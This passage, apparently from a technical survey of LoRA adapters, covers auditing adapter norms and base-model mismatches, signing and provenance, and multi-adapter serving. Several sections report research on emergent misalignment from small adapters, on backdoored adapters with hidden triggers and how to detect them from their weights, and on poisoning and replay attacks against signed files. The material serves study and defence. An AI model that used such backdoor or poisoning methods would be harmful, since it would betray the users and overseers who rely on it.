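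The spread over layers matters because the total norm alone may not show it. A total norm of 10 could come from a norm of 1 in each of a hundred matrices, or from a norm of 10 in one matrix and zero in the rest. Among the public adapters discussed next, the norms of individual layers within one adapter differed by an order of magnitude, which is normal.

### The two checks in *Audit Before You Merge*

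Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, set out to measure how much a model forgets when someone adds several public adapters to it. They found that some of the adapters were unfit for the experiment, and proposed two checks to run first:

- The base model named in the adapter's settings must be exactly the base in use.
- The norm of the whole delta must be greater than 1.0.

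Four of the six candidate adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed. The maths adapter had a norm of 16.6, the code adapter 1.7, the medical adapter 1.6 and the general-language adapter 1.1.

One of the two rejects was another "code" adapter, with a norm of 0.02. Its file is 160 megabytes, but attaching it changed the model's outputs by no more than rounding noise. The maths adapter has about 800 times the norm, and its file is only 13 megabytes. File size depends on rank, number format and the number of adapted matrices, so it doesn't indicate how strongly an adapter changes the model's outputs.

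The other rejected adapter had a norm of 46. Its Hugging Face page listed Llama 3.1 as the base model, but its settings file listed Llama 3. The two models have the same architecture, so the adapter loads without an error, but comparing the two listed names was enough to find the mismatch.

The cut-off of 1.0 is somewhat arbitrary, since any value from 0.1 to 1.0 leads to the same decisions. Aharon and colleagues write that this holds up to 1.5, but at 1.5 the general-language adapter would fail. The cut-off was chosen on six adapters for one 8-billion-parameter model, so it may not suit a much smaller model or an adapter that deliberately changes only one layer.

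#### How many public adapters pass

Aharon and colleagues had picked the six candidates by hand, so they also drew a sample. They searched the hub for adapters for two models, shuffled the results and took 40 for each model.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Loadable | 35 | 27 | 62 |
| Declare another base | 15 | 26 | 41 |
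| Near-zero norm | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Pass both checks | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In the larger sample, 7.5% of adapters passed. In smaller samples of the same kind, with 40 adapters per model, the pass rates were 10% for Llama-3.2-1B, 12.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

As Aharon and colleagues point out, the sample measures what happens to someone who searches for a model's name and uses what comes up. The hub's ranking also affected which adapters were sampled. The figures don't mean that more than 90% of public adapters are broken, since most of the Mistral adapters declare version 0.1 or 0.2 as their base and may work well on it. The table also doesn't account for at least four of the 35 loadable Llama adapters, because its 15 mismatches, 10 near-zero norms and 6 passes add up to only 31. Perhaps "near-zero" meant a stricter limit than 1.0 here.

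Requiring the declared base name to match exactly can also rule out a compatible adapter. Aharon and colleagues used a copy of Llama 3.1 that another organisation, NousResearch, had published under its own name. An adapter that declares Meta's original as its base would fail the match, even though the weights should be the same. A matching name can also be wrong if someone typed it in by mistake, so the researchers recorded hashes of the base files as well.

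The two checks catch different faults. In a hand-picked set of four Mistral adapters, two declared the wrong version but had ordinary norms of 3.6 and 7.2.

#### What one wrong-base adapter did

To see how much the rejected adapters mattered, Aharon and colleagues added different sets of adapters at full strength to Llama 3.1 and tested each resulting model on all 1,319 GSM8K problems.

| Adapters added | GSM8K score | Difference from the four that passed, in points |
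|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | |
| The four that passed | 61.5% | 0 |
| Those four and the near-zero adapter | 61.2% | −0.3 |
| Those four and the wrong-base adapter | 38.1% | −23.4 |
| Those four and both rejects | 36.7% | −24.8 |
| Maths, general language and both rejects | 49.1% | −12.4 |

The last row shows the set they would have used without an audit. They would then have reported that combining four adapters loses 21.6 points, when combining four sound adapters loses 9.2. Nearly all of the 12.4-point difference comes from the wrong-base adapter, since the near-zero one has almost no effect.

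It is less certain whether the mismatch itself caused the damage. The wrong-base adapter's norm was almost three times the next largest, and the experiment didn't test it on Llama 3, its correct base, where it might have lowered maths scores too. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to install the adapter, but it does matter for the claim that a wrong base typically lowers scores this much.

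How the adapters were combined mattered about as much as the audit. In the main run, adding the four sound adapters at full strength lowered GSM8K from 70.7% to 60.3% (the 61.5% above comes from a newer version of the test software). Adding them at half strength gave 70.5%, and TIES, a method that drops small entries and resolves sign conflicts, gave 71.2%. But none of the four had clearly improved GSM8K alone, so a method could do well here just by staying close to the base. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, every method lowered the score, from 62.8% to 44.5% at full strength, 56.1% at half strength and 54.3% with TIES.

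### A quick behavioural test that missed the wrong base

Aharon and colleagues tested whether running the model would reveal errors in the settings file. Using ten short prompts, they compared the base with and without each adapter. They measured how far the probabilities for the next token differed (the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical), how often the most likely token was the same, and how similar the 32-token continuations were.

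| Adapter | KL divergence | Same top token | Similarity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that passed | 0.01 to 0.42 | 60 to 80% | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Near-zero norm | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Wrong base | 0.10 | 80% | 0.75 |

The test confirmed that the near-zero adapter had no effect. The wrong-base adapter lowered the GSM8K score by more than 20 points, yet it was in the normal range on all three measures. KL divergence made the sound maths adapter look four times as suspicious as the wrong-base one.

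Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 share most of their training, so the mismatched adapter still produces fluent text. A maths problem takes many steps, and small errors can add up over a long answer without showing in the first 32 tokens. Ten prompts is also a very small sample. A longer test on the model's intended tasks would have found the problem, as the GSM8K run did, but it takes far more time than reading one line of a settings file.

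### Small adapters with large effects

There is good evidence that an adapter can be unsafe even if it has a low rank, few adapted layers or few trained numbers. An adapter can also be small in the sense of having a low norm, and a norm of 0.02 made one adapter harmless.

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated that experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice as the training data. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model grade the answers. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training on the risky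 advice began.

The rank-1 adapter in this experiment had α = 256, so the standard formula, s = α/r, gives it a scale of 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapter that Rao and colleagues also trained. An auditor who read the rank in the settings file but not α on the next line would badly underestimate the rank-1 adapter.

Rao and colleagues doubt how robust the phenomenon is. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model permanently. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training on risky advice made the model misaligned again. They also found no strong signal on StrongReject, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. The altered model mostly gave bad answers to innocent questions, which that test doesn't include.

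Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give rates for different ranks. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and sampled 800 answers to general questions at each rank. The figures are the share of all answers that were coherent and clearly misaligned:

| Rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
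| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3%, averaged over four runs, so the smallest adapter did the most damage. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. It may instead strengthen a malicious persona that the model already contains, which is easier because such a persona is somewhat inclined to write insecure code.

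This pattern may not generalize. Each rank had only one training run. The same ranks on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models all gave about 2% or less, with no peak at rank 1. With a lower learning rate, the rank-1 adapter on the large model learned nothing. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to how far each adapter trained, not to rank alone.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), Cundy trained the coding version of the same 32-billion-parameter model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each rank. Misalignment peaked at a different rank, around 50, but the rates were only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions. Cundy had expected very low ranks to be safe because they could learn too little. The two experiments don't settle which rank is worst, and an auditor can't assume that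 a low-rank adapter is safe.

Limiting the adapter to one layer doesn't remove the risk either. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, Pepe and Tipirneni (2025) trained the coding model with a single-layer adapter, trying four layers at ranks 4 and 32. Layers 21 and 41 produced strong misalignment, layer 31 a moderate amount, and layer 51 almost none. This is a good reason to record norms layer by layer, although the norms wouldn't have shown which of the four adapters was harmless.

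#### Thirteen trained numbers

A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of a large model still holds millions of numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It computes the singular value decomposition of each base matrix, keeps the two strongest directions, and trains only how to remix them:

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

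U, Σ and V come from the base matrix and stay fixed, as do the P matrices, which are random and 2 by 2. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share. With 13 such numbers, the whole trained update takes 26 bytes.

Using reinforcement learning on GSM8K, Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts. The size of the gain depends on how one scores the untrained model, because another of their tables gives it 88.2% on GSM8K. In that table, the untrained model averaged 40.3% across six maths benchmarks that include harder problems, and full fine-tuning raised the average to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters raised it to 50.1%, achieving about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

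Thirteen numbers can't hold much mathematics. Morris and colleagues think the model already had the knowledge and training changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. This resembles Drake and Eberstadt's explanation for misalignment, in which a small update also brings out something already in the base. Their explanation also suggests that how much a small adapter can do depends mostly on what the base can do. In these experiments, larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many as Llama models. All the tasks were mathematical, so there is no evidence yet that 26 bytes could make a model misaligned.

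TinyLoRA also prevents the measurements described above, because its delta depends on the base model's singular values. An auditor who has only the 26 bytes can't compute the delta's norm.

### Detecting harmful and poisoned adapters from the weights

A delta's size is a weak guide to harm, but its direction and shape are more informative. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested direction in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026). Their method, TRACE, needs reference adapters trained on the same base to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. It estimates how far an unknown delta resembles the average harmful delta rather than the others. The comparisons need only small matrices, because the overlap between two plain LoRA deltas is s₁s₂ × trace(B₁ᵀB₂ · A₂A₁ᵀ).

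In one experiment, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on identical prompts, with one adapter learning to comply with the harmful ones and the other to refuse. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful adapter above a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. TRACE scored 0.99 and the norm alone scored 0.74. Across all four test settings, TRACE scored between 0.91 and 1.00, the norm between 0.64 and 0.74, and a set of statistics on the singular values between 0.63 and 0.68.

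Singular values do better against backdoors. A poisoned adapter behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a simple link from a trigger to a fixed response should concentrate the delta in few directions. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five numbers:

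- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the delta's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

A logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted and tuned it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. They did this separately for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The regression classified every test adapter correctly for all three models.

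Here too the norm alone was close to useless, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61, and the largest singular value was little better. Measures of shape were the most predictive, but the best one varied: kurtosis for Llama (0.98), the largest singular value's share for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). Each new model family therefore needs its own set of labelled adapters.

In the Llama adapters, the strongest direction sometimes revealed the planted response. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated that direction into the 20 tokens it favoured most. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, a token from the planted response typically ranked around fifth. At 1%, the 20 tokens usually included none from the planted response, although the detector still caught those adapters.

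A perfect score on 50 poisoned and 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6% and a false-alarm rate just as high. On a hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters, a false-alarm rate of even 1% would flag thousands of clean files. The test conditions were also favorable. The poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the training set, and all the adapters had rank 16 and sat on layer 21, which the researchers had chosen partly because clean and poisoned adapters are easy to tell apart there. Their separability index was 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.07 at layer 9.

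The main assumption is that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. Rewriting the factors with some matrix G won't help an attacker, because all 20 numbers depend only on the delta. Training the adapter to spread the backdoor over more directions or matrices might help. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect this to make the backdoor less effective, but they haven't tested it.

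## Signing adapter files and recording where they came from

An auditor's measurements apply only to the exact files measured. If someone later edits α in the settings file, or replaces the weights under the same name, the measurements no longer describe what the server runs. Digital signatures handle this problem well, because anyone can use them to check who signed the files and whether the files have changed since. An adapter's behaviour also depends on files outside its directory, above all the base model, and signatures help less with this.

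### Hashes, signatures and transparency logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest.

To make a digital signature, the signer computes a digest of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes this procedure for models and datasets. A transparency log is a public list of signing events that people can add to but can't delete from. A company can watch the log for signatures made in its name without permission.

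### Signing and verifying an adapter directory

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) set out a standard format for signing models in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, and Sigstore, an open-source signing project, maintains the tool that implements the format. OMS works on any directory of model files, so it works on an adapter's. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the layers, which come down to five steps:

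1. Hash every file. The tool computes a digest for `adapter_model.safetensors`, `adapter_config.json` and anything else in the directory, such as a chat template.
2. Build the manifest. The tool lists each file's path with its digest and wraps the list in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files.
3. Sign the manifest. The tool signs the statement with the signer's private key and puts statement and signature in one envelope.
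4. Store the bundle. The tool adds what a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves everything in a separate file, for example `model.sig`. The signature is detached, so the adapter files stay as they were.
5. Verify before loading. The verifier checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer, hashes the files again, and compares the digests with the manifest.

Red Hat deleted the settings file from a signed copy of an IBM Granite model, and verification failed. Changing α in a signed adapter's settings would also make verification fail, even if the weights were untouched.

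One signature over the whole list protects better than a separate signature on each file, because verification fails if files from different revisions are mixed. Suppose revision 6 of an adapter has α = 32 and revision 7 has α = 16. If each file were signed separately, someone could put the settings from revision 6 next to the weights from revision 7. Both signatures would be valid, but the update would be twice as strong as its trainer intended.

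Signing protects only the files listed in the manifest. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, signers can leave files out, and verifiers can choose to ignore unlisted files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap by changing templates and metadata while the signed weights stay valid. Signing the entire bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so. Sigstore's release notes also mention a bug in version 1.0 of the tool, since fixed, that made the command line report success after a failed verification.

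### Keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS accepts several kinds of signing key, which differ mainly in how the verifier identifies the key's owner and what happens if the key leaks.

| Method | What the verifier needs | If an attacker gets the signer's secret |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key pair | The signer's public key, from a source the verifier trusts | The attacker can sign until every verifier stops accepting the key |
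| Certificate | The certificate of an authority that vouches for the signer | The attacker can sign until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it |
| Sigstore's keyless signing | The signer's expected identity and the service that confirms it | The attacker has to control the signer's account, and each signature appears in the log |

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes keyless signing, which uses keys that nobody has to store. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the signer's identity to a new key for just long enough to sign one model. The signing tool then records the signature and certificate in the transparency log and saves a proof of the log entry in the bundle, so verifiers can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

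The signing identity can also belong to an automated job, which suits a system that regularly trains new adapter revisions. The verifier can then require a signature from a specific training workflow and reject one from an employee's laptop. Companies that don't want their signing events in a public log can run a private copy of Sigstore, and those that prefer ordinary keys can keep them on a hardware device. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents both options. It also advises signers to monitor the log, since logging makes a rogue signature visible but doesn't prevent it.

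### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity signed these exact bytes. It doesn't show that the adapter is accurate or safe, because the trainer of a backdoored adapter can also give it a valid signature.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes claims about integrity (the file has this digest), provenance (it came from this process and these inputs) and properties (it got this score on this test). Signing a claim ties it to whoever made it. A signed statement that an adapter scored 91% on a safety test shows who reported the score, but the verifier still has to decide whether to believe them. CoSAI argues that signers caught making false claims lose trust. This deters a large company with a reputation more than an anonymous account that can start again under a new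 name.

Signatures are still useful for safety work because they link test results to a specific file. If an evaluator signs a report that includes the adapter's digest, an operator can confirm that the adapter in production is the one the evaluator tested.

### Why signing the adapter alone is not enough

Two servers can load the same signed adapter and behave differently, because the output depends on the base weights, the tokenizer (which turns text into the numbers the model takes as input), the scale, and how the loading software interprets the file. The scale is in the settings file, so the signature covers it. The base weights are usually outside the directory, and the settings file identifies them only by name, if at all. The audit of Llama and Mistral adapters found that public adapters often list a different base from the one a user searched for. Some loading software also ignores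 settings such as PiSSA's initialisation method.

Even if a base model is signed, the copy in use may not be the signed one, because many people run a quantized copy made by someone other than the model's developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. None recorded the full build environment, which an outsider would need to rebuild the quantized file bit for bit.

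For four repositories that disclosed everything else, Liu and Tsai filled in the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each matrix. They could then rebuild seven of the eight files exactly on ordinary x86 processors.

An adapter's manifest needs the digest of the base file that the server actually loads. A signature on that file doesn't show that it is a faithful copy of the developer's model, because whoever quantized the model could have tampered with the file before signing it. To prove that it is faithful, someone must rebuild the file from the original weights, so the manifest should also include the digest of those weights and the quantization recipe.

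### An example manifest

The following manifest describes revision 7 of a fictional customer-support adapter, with shortened digests. The last column marks what OMS and the two main software inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can carry.

| Field | Example value | Standard or custom? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter files | weights `91c4…`, settings `0be7…` | Standard, in the OMS file list |
| Base digest | `5d20…`, the 4-bit file that the server loads | Standard, as the hash of a component |
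| Original base | `e8a1…`, with the quantization recipe | Standard for the digest, custom for the recipe |
| Tokenizer digest | `77f3…` | Standard, as the hash of a component |
| Loader | server image `c602…` | Standard, as a dependency |
| Rank | 16 | Custom name in a general field |
| Scale | α = 32, s = α/r = 2 | Custom name in a general field |
| Target modules | query and value matrices | Custom name in a general field |
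| Training data | support-logs-2026-09, `3fa9…` | Standard, as a dataset reference |
| Parent revision | revision 6, `b81d…` | Standard, as lineage |
| Evaluation record | test report `d4e7…` | Standard for scores, custom for what counts as a pass |
| Revision number | 7 | Standard as a version label, custom as a rule against older revisions |

The simplest way to protect these fields is to save them in a file in the adapter directory before signing, so that OMS hashes it with the rest. That file can't contain its own digest or a digest of the whole directory, so the adapter's digests stay in the OMS list. The rank, scale and target modules are already in `adapter_config.json`. Repeating them in the new file makes them easier for a policy tool to read, but the operator has to check that the two copies agree.

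The base digest also has no effect unless software compares it with the file on disk, and the operator may have to add that check.

### The state of the standards in 2026

In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues described plans to support an optional annotations section in OMS signatures. ralphbean later opposed this in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the project's GitHub page, arguing that OMS should cover only the model files and that other records should have their own signatures. If the model's signature covered a growing file of test reports, adding a report would break the signature. In April 2026, ralphbean closed *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*, which would have kept all the signed records in one file, and moved the work to another request.

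For an adapter, this suggests putting facts that are fixed at training time in the signed directory and publishing later evaluations as separate signed statements. However, someone can then delete an unfavourable report without breaking the adapter's signature. ralphbean proposes that operators require certain reports from certain signers. That would catch a missing approval, but not a missing warning that the operator never expected.

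CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components and their origins. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, which covers machine learning models. CycloneDX published its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* (2026) in March, scheduled version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. SPDX (2026) published a release candidate of version 3.1 in January, for testing only. Version 3.1 raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and updates the AI and dataset profiles, according to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026). Both formats can describe an adapter as a model with a parent, but its rank and target modules have to go in general-purpose fields, so two publishers may well name them differently.

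SLSA is a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software. Sigstore has a separate project that generates SLSA records for models trained through GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. An SLSA record can support the manifest's training-data and parent fields with evidence from the system that ran the training, which is stronger evidence than the trainer's own description.

An unsigned bill of materials is only a description. Sharif makes this criticism of lineage in CycloneDX and SPDX in a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Governments have begun to say what a bill of materials for AI should contain. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports voluntary joint guidance from June.

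### Verifying the adapter that actually runs

Often, a tool verifies an adapter file's digest, and the inference software then reopens the file from the same path. Someone with write access can replace the file between these two steps. CoSAI recommends verifying immediately before loading, which leaves less time for a replacement but doesn't make one impossible.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service that closes this gap. It is for an adapter owner and a client who want to work together on a cloud that neither trusts, without revealing the adapter or the prompts to each other. Intel TDX is a processor feature that runs a virtual machine whose memory the cloud operator can't read.

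1. The owner and the client each send the virtual machine a fresh random challenge. The machine returns a hardware-signed report that covers the challenge, the software it booted, and the public key of their encrypted connection.
2. Each party compares the report with the software it has approved. The owner then sends the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client can send prompts.
3. The service checks the digests of the base, tokenizer, settings and decrypted adapter in memory, and passes those same bytes to the inference engine. It never reopens the files, so changing one after the check has no effect.

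An adapter can pass every digest check and still do nothing, for example if the software sets its scale to zero. Before attaching the adapter, the service checks the names and shapes of its matrices, its rank and its scale. Li and colleagues also compared enabled, disabled and zero-scale adapters on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The enabled adapter changed the outputs, while the other two settings gave identical text. This comparison used only two prompts on a local machine. It shows that the software can attach an adapter properly, but the service doesn't repeat this test for each new adapter.

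In other tests, the software rejected packages with the wrong identifier, digest, key or size. An unplanned test occurred when an automatic update changed three boot-menu entries and the verifier blocked the release of the adapter key. This was the correct response, but it means even a harmless system update can stop the service until both parties approve the update.

The protected service and an unprotected copy gave identical output on all 400 dialogue tests for each model. On the larger of two test machines, the protection added about a quarter of a second per request. Running on a CPU slows the service more. In a separate speed test, the 8-billion-parameter model took 15.1 seconds per answer on the protected CPU and 0.41 seconds on an NVIDIA H20 GPU in its own confidential mode. Each virtual machine also holds only one adapter, so the design loses the efficiency of serving many adapters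 together. Both parties have to trust Intel's hardware, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker on the host may still learn something from timing and memory access patterns.

### ZKLoRA: checking an adapter without seeing it

*ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) addresses a narrower problem. A buyer wants evidence that a private adapter works with a given base model before paying, but the seller won't hand over the weights until the buyer pays. ZKLoRA uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs.

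The buyer runs the base model. At each adapted matrix, the buyer sends the input x to the seller, who returns BAx, and the buyer adds this to Wx. Afterwards, for each matrix, the seller generates a proof that the returned values came from the declared calculation. The buyer checks the proofs and rejects the adapter if any fails.

Checking a proof takes one to two seconds per matrix, but the seller's work takes much longer. For Llama-3.3-70B with 80 adapted matrices, setup averaged 54.9 seconds per matrix and generating the proof averaged 46.9 seconds, so doing the matrices one after another would take about two and a quarter hours. The test input was only 15 tokens, in three sequences of five.

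The protocol's proof shows that the seller did the low-rank arithmetic correctly on the inputs received. Roy and colleagues claim more, saying the protocol verifies that an adapter is compatible with its base and "works as claimed", but two random matrices of the right shape would pass. The buyer has to judge the adapter's quality from its outputs. The proofs also don't commit the buyer to particular base activations, so a third party can't use them to confirm which base was involved. Roy and colleagues leave that commitment to future work.

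Secrecy is also limited, because the buyer sees both x and BAx. If BA has 4,096 columns, the buyer can in principle solve for it, apart from rounding, using 4,096 linearly independent inputs and their outputs. Fifteen tokens are far too few, but a buyer who kept using the remote adapter for ordinary work could soon collect enough.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that someone carried out the LoRA fine-tuning steps correctly, without revealing the model's parameters or the training data.

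### Revocation and replay

An adapter's signature stays valid even if the adapter turns out to be bad. Suppose revision 6 leaks customer data and its owner replaces it with revision 7. An attacker who can write to the adapter store can then carry out a replay attack by putting back revision 6 with its original signature. Verification succeeds because the files match the manifest and the signer is the expected one.

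Revoking the signer's certificate is a poor way to withdraw a bad adapter, since it can also cast doubt on every good adapter signed with it. In keyless signing, the certificate expires soon after the signing, so it can't usefully be revoked later. *One Signature Certificates* (Santesson and Housley, 2026) proposes certificates that each cover a single signature and are never revoked. With either method, the owner has to withdraw the adapter itself, identifying it by its digest.

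Red Hat (2026) advises operators to pin adapters by digest, because a label such as `latest` can later point to a different file. A server pinned to revision 7's digest will reject revision 6. But if revision 7 proves faulty, the server will keep accepting it until someone changes the pin. Checking a list of withdrawn digests can prevent this, provided an attacker can't replay an old copy of the list.

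To stop attackers from passing off an old version as current, software update systems commonly have the publisher sign a short statement of the current version that expires after a few days. For adapters, the statement would include the revision number and digest, and the server would refuse any revision older than the newest one it had accepted. The server couldn't distinguish a deliberate rollback from an attack, so the owner would have to sign a new statement authorising the rollback.

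The random challenges in the TDX service stop an attacker from replaying an old hardware report. They don't prevent the use of an old adapter, but the owner can do so by refusing to release its decryption key the next time the service starts. This works only while the adapter stays encrypted outside the protected machine, because the owner can't take back an unencrypted copy.

### How far signing has spread

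Some large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, although its *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean listed a Hugging Face feature for signing the files it receives as a goal for the OMS project. Hugging Face had no such feature at the time.

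Signed adapters seem to be much rarer. Red Hat wrote in September 2026 that nobody signs adapter files the way they would sign a container image, but it gave no count, and some organisations may sign adapters internally. Red Hat recommended recording who trained each adapter, from what base and on what data, and signing the result. The commands that sign a model directory also sign an adapter directory, so the obstacle doesn't appear to be technical.

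## Serving many adapters and swapping them while the server runs

A server that keeps adapters separate needs only one copy of the base model in GPU memory, whichever adapters its users request. One request can use a customer-support adapter while another in the same batch uses a coding adapter and a third uses none. The operator can also replace an adapter without restarting the server. Swapping the weights is fairly simple. Handling text the server has already processed is harder, because the intermediate results it saved are correct only for the adapter that produced them.

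### How one batch uses several adapters

Servers batch requests because reading the base weights from memory is slow, and one read can serve the whole batch. Separate adapters fit this well. In y = Wx + sB(Ax), the server computes Wx for every request in a single multiplication and then adds each request's own thin term. With the matrix W from the 2 by 2 example, whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 3), a batch of three might look like this:

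| Adapter | Input | Shared step, Wx | Own term, sB(Ax) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, −1), B = (1, 2), s = 2 | (3, 1) | (7, 6) | (4, 8) | (11, 14) |
| A = (1, 1), B = (0, 1), s = 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 7) | (0, 3) | (4, 10) |
| None | (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 4) |

Merging would remove the extra term, but that copy of the base could then serve only one adapter.

The extra arithmetic is small, but the extra time is not. Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, use a formula for the number of arithmetic operations the GPU does per byte it moves when it multiplies by A:

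1 / (1/r + 1/b + 1/d)

Here b is the number of tokens that share the adapter and d is the width of the input. The result is always below r. An NVIDIA H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so with a rank-16 adapter it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

Adapters add little to the time for prefill, when the server processes many prompt tokens at once, because the base multiplications take most of that time. They slow decoding much more, because each request produces one token at a time and the GPU has to fetch a whole adapter for that token. On Llama-3.1-8B, an H100 produced 3,606 tokens per second without adapters. With 32 adapters and requests spread evenly among them, a design that skips the adapter during decoding stayed close to that speed and was 1.93 times as fast as ordinary LoRA. Ordinary LoRA therefore ran at roughly half the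 speed of the base model, even at rank 1.

### Punica, S-LoRA and the engines of 2026

Two research systems from 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, made this kind of serving practical. Standard batched multiplication applies the same matrix to every item, so it doesn't work when each request has its own A and B. Punica introduced kernels (small GPU programs) that handle a batch with a different adapter for each request. S-LoRA keeps adapters in CPU memory and copies them to the GPU as requests need them, much as an operating system pages data in from disk. According to Lanpouthakoun and colleagues, vLLM now combines kernels based on Punica's with S-LoRA's approach to paging. SGLang also uses techniques from both systems.

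In vLLM, a client chooses an adapter by putting its name where the model's name normally goes. Some systems add a router that makes the choice. Robinson, Saupe and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI*, describe extending adapter serving to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. They wanted to cut costs, since a company with many custom models often pays for idle GPUs when no single model gets enough traffic.

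SGLang allows eight adapters per batch by default. When its GPU slots are full, it evicts the adapter that has gone unused the longest. An operator can pin a busy adapter to keep it on the GPU, but can't fill every slot with pinned adapters, because requests for any other adapter would then wait forever.

SGLang can also load one adapter while the GPU computes with another, though this feature is off by default. Overlapping the two cut the median wait for the first token by about 35% in a test designed to stress adapter loading, but it can also slow processing by splitting a batch. SGLang's documentation gives an example with four adapters that take 2 milliseconds each to load and prompts that take 20 milliseconds to process. Loading all four adapters first and processing the prompts as one batch takes 28 milliseconds. Overlapping can split the batch into four, which takes 82 milliseconds.

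In both engines, whoever runs the base model also holds the adapters. *Symbiosis* (Gupta, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) separates these roles. A provider runs the base layers as a shared service, while each client runs its own adapter and attention layers and keeps its own key-value cache, all of which can be on a separate machine. At every base layer, the client sends its intermediate values to the provider and gets the result back, so it never has to hand over its adapter. On Llama2-13B, this arrangement also let the same GPUs fine-tune four times as many adapters in the same time.

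### A hot swap, step by step

Suppose a server is running revision 6 of an adapter and its operator wants to switch to revision 7.

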